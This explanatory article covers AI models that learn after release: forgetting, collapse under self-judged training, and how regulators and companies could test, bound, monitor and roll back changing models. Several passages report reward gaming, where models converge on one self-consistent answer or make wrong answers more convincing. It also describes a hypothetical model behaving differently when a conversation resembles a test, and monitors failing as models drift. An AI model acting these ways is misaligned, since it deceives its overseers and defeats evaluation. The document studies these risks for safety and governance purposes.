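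Marek and colleagues also found that using an adapter does not always prevent forgetting. In one experiment, a model trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one trained the ordinary way. It worked better to have the model generate sample text before training, then penalise any change in its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting in a 1-billion-parameter model learning a hardware design language. Kongsilp's replay contained only recent lessons, so it included no telecom material to counter forgetting.

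The source of the training examples also matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Both could reach similar performance on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

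A simple experiment shows why. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. If the network already tends to answer "4" for even digits, reinforcement learning rewards that answer and changes little. Supervised training might give "8" as the answer to imitate, which is equally correct but requires a larger change. When the supervised answers were chosen to stay as close as possible to the network's existing behaviour, they caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training method matters less than how far it moves the model.

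*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion across several tasks and model families, and attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to on-policy data. Both results support O'Neill's warning about repeated updates by imitation. A model's old answers can also be used for replay. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model on a series of tasks lowered its scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying the model's own outputs reduced that drop to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.3 points with a budget of 1%. Replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying ordinary stored examples, which suggests that replayed answers must be good as well as familiar to the model.

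Kongsilp's model imitated its own recent attempts, which should have limited forgetting, yet its telecom scores still fell. Low capacity and the narrow range of lessons are plausible reasons. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much forgetting to the output embeddings (the weights a model uses to choose its next token) of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Changing how those weights train removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven of the paper's eight tests. Those weights can't explain the drop in Kongsilp's model, because its adapter left them unchanged.

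Self-distillation is more promising for larger models. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. The model kept all three skills with self-distillation, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined soon after training moved to the next. On the science questions, self-distillation beat fine-tuning by 7 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but did worse for a 3-billion-parameter model. The method requires a model to use an example in its context, which small models do poorly. Self-distillation would therefore probably not have helped the even smaller models in Kongsilp's experiment.

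### Models that grade their own work

Forgetting doesn't explain why self-judging runs declined after reaching scores above 50. By then the model was completing most purchases, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. Between 17% and 47% of its lessons were failures, but among the self-judging runs alone, that share poorly predicted how each run ended. Kongsilp's experiment doesn't establish the cause, but other experiments have found the same rise and fall in larger models, and their results suggest that the judge is the cause.

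*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by having it answer each problem many times and rewarding the answers that matched its most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On one difficult set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earned the reward because its answers agreed with each other.

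In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained it on those judgments. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. Its wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. A panel of three models from different companies accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

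Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason step by step, it was right far more often and its verdicts were much closer to the truth. A judge can wrongly accept an answer only if the answer is wrong, so self-judging is riskiest for a model that often fails, as Kongsilp's did at the start.

When the judge had to solve the problem before considering the proposed answer, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. This method works for problems with one correct answer that the judge can find. It would be harder to apply in a shop, where several pairs of loafers might satisfy the same request.

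A few true answers can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model rewarded by an evaluator's opinions eventually collapsed in a similar way. Including true answers for 1% or 10% of the problems prevented this. A shopping assistant might get comparable evidence from occasional returns or human checks, although no one has tested this in Kongsilp's setting.

### Three nights of better lessons

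A developer could also repair failed attempts instead of waiting for rare successes. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an assistant that served one invented user for several days. Each night, a stronger model rewrote the assistant's attempts as corrected examples and ran them in the simulated environment. The assistant trained only on the examples that passed the checks, then made new attempts. The stronger model replaced the earliest bad step in each new attempt and let the assistant finish the task from there. The assistant was then trained with reinforcement learning, which compared the original attempts with the repaired ones.

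Scores on new tasks rose after each of the three nights, reaching 33.4 out of 100 for an assistant with 4 billion parameters. Two memory systems and OpenClaw-RL scored 16–18. The 4-billion-parameter assistant still did well on tasks from earlier days. Training took about an hour and a half a night on eight data-centre processors, far beyond what a phone could do.

This approach addresses both problems that hurt Kongsilp's model by producing more lessons and testing them before training. But three nights are too few to show whether the gains last. In Kongsilp's shop with the more realistic user, the model that judged itself with access to what the user said had reached 48 by day 3 but was down to 15 by day 14.

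## Rules and tests for models that change after release

Test results from day 3 for Kongsilp's self-judging model would have been badly wrong by day 14. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees this as a general problem for AI safety. A government institute tests one set of weights and reports what the model can do and refuses to do. If the model then learns from its users, its weights soon differ from the ones the institute tested.

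A model that learns after release mixes training with testing. According to Transformer, Yejin Choi, whose company Noeri promises models that improve from use, said at Davos in January 2026 that machine learning students learn to regard such mixing as "almost a sin".

### How a test result goes out of date

Besides refusing less often, the Oxford initiative's hypothetical coding assistant could change in other ways that its original tests would miss. It might get better at attacking computers by learning from security researchers' legitimate discussions of software flaws. It might also become more cautious whenever formal, systematic questions make a conversation resemble a test. Its test results would then stay good while its behaviour in ordinary use got worse.

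These are thought experiments, and in January 2026 the Oxford initiative considered this kind of learning still some way off for the leading models. But ordinary training already has unplanned effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that became more likely to talk about goblins because its developers had rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. This did little harm, but few safety tests would check for it.

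Models that change after release also create legal problems. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. A model could gain dangerous skills through use and still stay below that threshold. Liability would also be harder to determine. In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect it.

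### Testing every version

A company can test every checkpoint before releasing it, as Cursor does. This works if the versions are distinct and the tests run automatically. Testing every checkpoint for the most serious risks is much harder. For example, experts check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon by giving it increasingly sophisticated requests, and they can't repeat that process for a new checkpoint every five hours.

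Frequent releases also give faults more chances to get past testing. Suppose one update in 100 has a serious fault, and the tests catch 95% of those. A company that releases four updates a year would let a faulty one through about once in 500 years, compared with about once a year for a company that releases five a day (1,825 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9). Smaller updates probably go wrong less often, but their fault rate would have to be more than 400 times lower to make up the difference.

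Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update if the system learns separately for each user. They propose sandboxes, in which many copies of the system learn from long series of controlled interactions before release. Testers periodically pause the learning to run ordinary safety tests, because a model that kept learning during a test might learn to pass it.

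Sandbox tests can show how often a system fails, but they can't prove that it won't. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small early differences may grow until prediction becomes impossible, and that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which no test run reaches. Some of Kongsilp's shopping runs thrived while others collapsed under the same conditions, which illustrates both problems. A developer who had tried only two runs might have seen only ones that thrived.

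### Limits on how far a model may change

The Oxford initiative also suggests "drift bounds", which would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed its tests. If it moved further, the company would have to test it again. The initiative doesn't specify a measure. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current model from the tested one. Researchers already use this measure to study forgetting.

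A limit on the average divergence across test prompts can miss a dangerous change while flagging a harmless one. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request 99% of the time when tested but 50% of the time after months of use. Counting only whether it refuses, the divergence for that request is 1.61. If one test prompt in 1,000 is of this kind, the average rises by just 0.0016. If the model also starts half its replies with a greeting, up from a fifth, that adds 0.22 to the average, nearly 140 times as much. Separate limits for refusals and other important behaviours would work better, but only for behaviours that someone had thought to list.

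The limit on how far a model's score may drop also has to compare each release with the same fixed version. If each new version may score one point lower than the last, the score can fall 20 points over 20 releases without breaking the rule.

A more ambitious idea is to check the model's internal workings. If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, a company could check those features after every update and might detect a change in them before the model's behaviour changed. The Oxford initiative acknowledges that no mature tools exist for this, because current methods describe models whose weights don't change.

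### Monitoring, staged release and rollback

Companies can also monitor a model in use. The Oxford initiative suggests that they log what the model learns and give regulators a live view of its behaviour. But a monitor designed for the released version may become unreliable as the model changes. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, it might flag requests that the model has since learned to handle and miss new kinds of failure. They propose training monitors on sandbox data to predict how a system will change, so that a company could pause its learning in time. Wilf-Townsend adds that monitoring each user's version could raise serious privacy concerns.

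In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first. This limits the damage from common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. The company would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once, and it could still go unnoticed.

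When a problem appears, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a rollback changes only the weights. Notes that the bad version saved about users stay in memory, and its conversations stay in the logs that the company may use to train the next version, unless the company removes them.

### Permission in advance for medical devices

The review *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the US system for medical devices as the most developed model for approving future changes. The maker of a device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let makers obtain permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control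 Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** The maker lists each change, how often it expects to make updates, and whether software or people will carry them out. It also states whether every device will get the same update or whether, for example, each hospital's version will adapt separately.
- **Modification protocol:** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users. It sets the pass marks before it has any results.
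- **Impact assessment:** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the new version passes the plan's tests, the maker can update the label, inform users and release it. But if the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins, the maker can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no test for prediction.

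In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The maker probably needs to submit a new application even if the software has improved, because the testing didn't follow the plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to seizure of the device or a court injunction.

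The FDA will consider plans for devices that update automatically, and recommends setting boundaries for those updates. It also asks whether the maker has a plan for returning to an earlier version. The current edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a change plan. In June 2026 the FDA added change plans to the rules for one class of device, software that takes measurements from medical scans. Under the order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (Federal Register, 2026), the label must describe the changes made so far and include a version history, which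 is more information than chatbot users usually get about an update.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, shows how a plan works in practice. The software analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that is hard to distinguish from similar conditions. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence.

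Imvaria first applied for FDA authorisation of Fibresolve in June 2022, and the FDA granted it in 2024. The agency explained its doubts in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. The test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not hold for modern equipment. The FDA also disagreed with how the study had defined success. It found a "small probable benefit" and required a further study using modern scans after the device went on sale.

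The FDA's database shows that Imvaria applied on 30 June 2025 to add a change plan. The FDA cleared it on 7 November (FDA, 2025). The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. Statistical tests chosen in advance must show that each new version performs at least about as well as the previous one.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second version. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The new version adds a second type of neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the old model. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study.

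| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients flagged, all scans | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, all scans | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| IPF patients flagged, thin-slice scans | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, thin-slice scans | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

Fibresolve is meant to analyse thin-slice scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan only required version 2 to be clearly no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. On all scans, the plausible range for the change in the share of IPF patients flagged was −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed easily.

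If Imvaria can compare each version with the one before, the 10-point margin could let performance fall with each update, but fixed thresholds limit the total drop. One requires a new version to flag significantly more than 30% of IPF patients. At the usual 5% significance level, that means at least 33 of the 83. Version 1 flagged 34, so a version that flagged two fewer would fail.

The test data is a bigger weakness. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison precise, because any difference must come from the software. But Imvaria tested version 2 on the same old scans, so the comparison can't resolve the FDA's original doubts about modern ones. If Imvaria also tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on these patients, it may come to favour changes that happen to work well on them.

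Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan was part of Fibresolve's original authorisation, but the FDA's letter shows that it came later. Version 2 was trained on the same patients as version 1 and learned nothing from the doctors who used the product. Fibresolve therefore shows that a planned update can pass quickly through the regulatory system, but a device that adapts to its users is a harder case.

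Planning changes to a chatbot would be harder still, because a company could not list everything that a day's feedback might change in a model that answers questions on every subject. It could write a plan for one narrow change, such as reducing broken tool calls, with a test and a pass mark.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on learning after release. Both apply only to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, but usually not general-purpose chatbots.

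Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, suppose a hospital uses a tool to decide who gets a scan. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease, but the tool sends 80% of the first group for scans and only 40% of the second. If 10% of the scanned patients in each group have the disease, the hospital finds 80 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A tool retrained on those records, with unscanned patients counted as healthy, would learn that the disease is half as common in the second group and might send even fewer of them for scans. Scanning a small random sample from both groups would expose the error.

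Like the FDA's plans, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act lets providers define changes in advance. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider defined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. An EU provider can't be sure whether "monthly retraining to maintain accuracy" would be enough, whereas the FDA asks for specific changes and pass marks.

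Medical devices must also comply with a separate EU regulation, which has its own rules on significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of repeated assessments often leads makers to sell models that never change. The reform would add advance plans for changes to that regulation too. These plans cover only changes that a maker can foresee, so they are less useful for a system that learns from unpredictable users.

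Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026 to most systems and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers can find the dates that now apply in the Act as amended in 2026.

### Consent to training

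None of these rules settles whether a company may train on a particular person's conversations. Chatbot companies mostly handle this through their terms of service and a setting that users can turn off.

Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train on ordinary Claude chats by default. That month, it introduced new terms and asked people on its free, Pro and Max plans whether to allow this, giving existing users until 8 October to decide. The switch in the notice was already set to allow training, so anyone who clicked "accept" without turning it off had agreed. The choice covered new chats and any old ones that the user reopened. Anthropic said it would keep data for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. The change did not affect business customers.

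ChatGPT and Gemini also used personal chats for training by default in late 2025. ChatGPT users could turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" or open a temporary chat. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, though a court order in a copyright case made it keep them for several months that year. Gemini users could turn off their activity history, and Google then kept chats for up to 72 hours. With the history on, Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and it could keep chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Companies revise these terms often, and users can check the current ones on the settings page.

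OpenAI warned that it might train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if that user had turned training off. Someone who pressed thumbs-down on a poor answer about a medical problem could therefore allow OpenAI to train on everything they had written in that conversation.

### Why deletion does not undo training

Deleting a chat before training keeps it out of the next model, but deleting it afterwards removes the stored text without changing the weights. The company can't simply subtract the chat's effect, because every later update started from weights the chat had already changed.

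Subtracting a user's update from a model may not remove that user's full effect, because later updates depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each piece of feedback moves it halfway towards that user's preferred value. Ana prefers 10, so the weight moves to 5. Ben prefers 6, so it then moves to 5.5. Ana later asks the company to remove her data. Subtracting the 5 that her feedback added leaves 0.5, but training on Ben's feedback alone would have given 3. Ben's feedback added only 0.5 because Ana's had already moved the weight most of the way to 6.

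To get the right answer, the company has to go back to the checkpoint from before Ana's feedback and repeat all the later training without it. This is easy with one weight and two users, but for a large model it could mean repeating months of training for each request. A company that releases several versions a day would soon have hundreds of later versions to replace. A personal adapter avoids the problem because the company can simply delete it, as long as the company trained nothing else on the same conversations.

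The update logs that the Oxford initiative recommends would help a company find out which versions of the model a conversation had influenced. But a log detailed enough to show this would preserve information about conversations that users had asked the company to delete.
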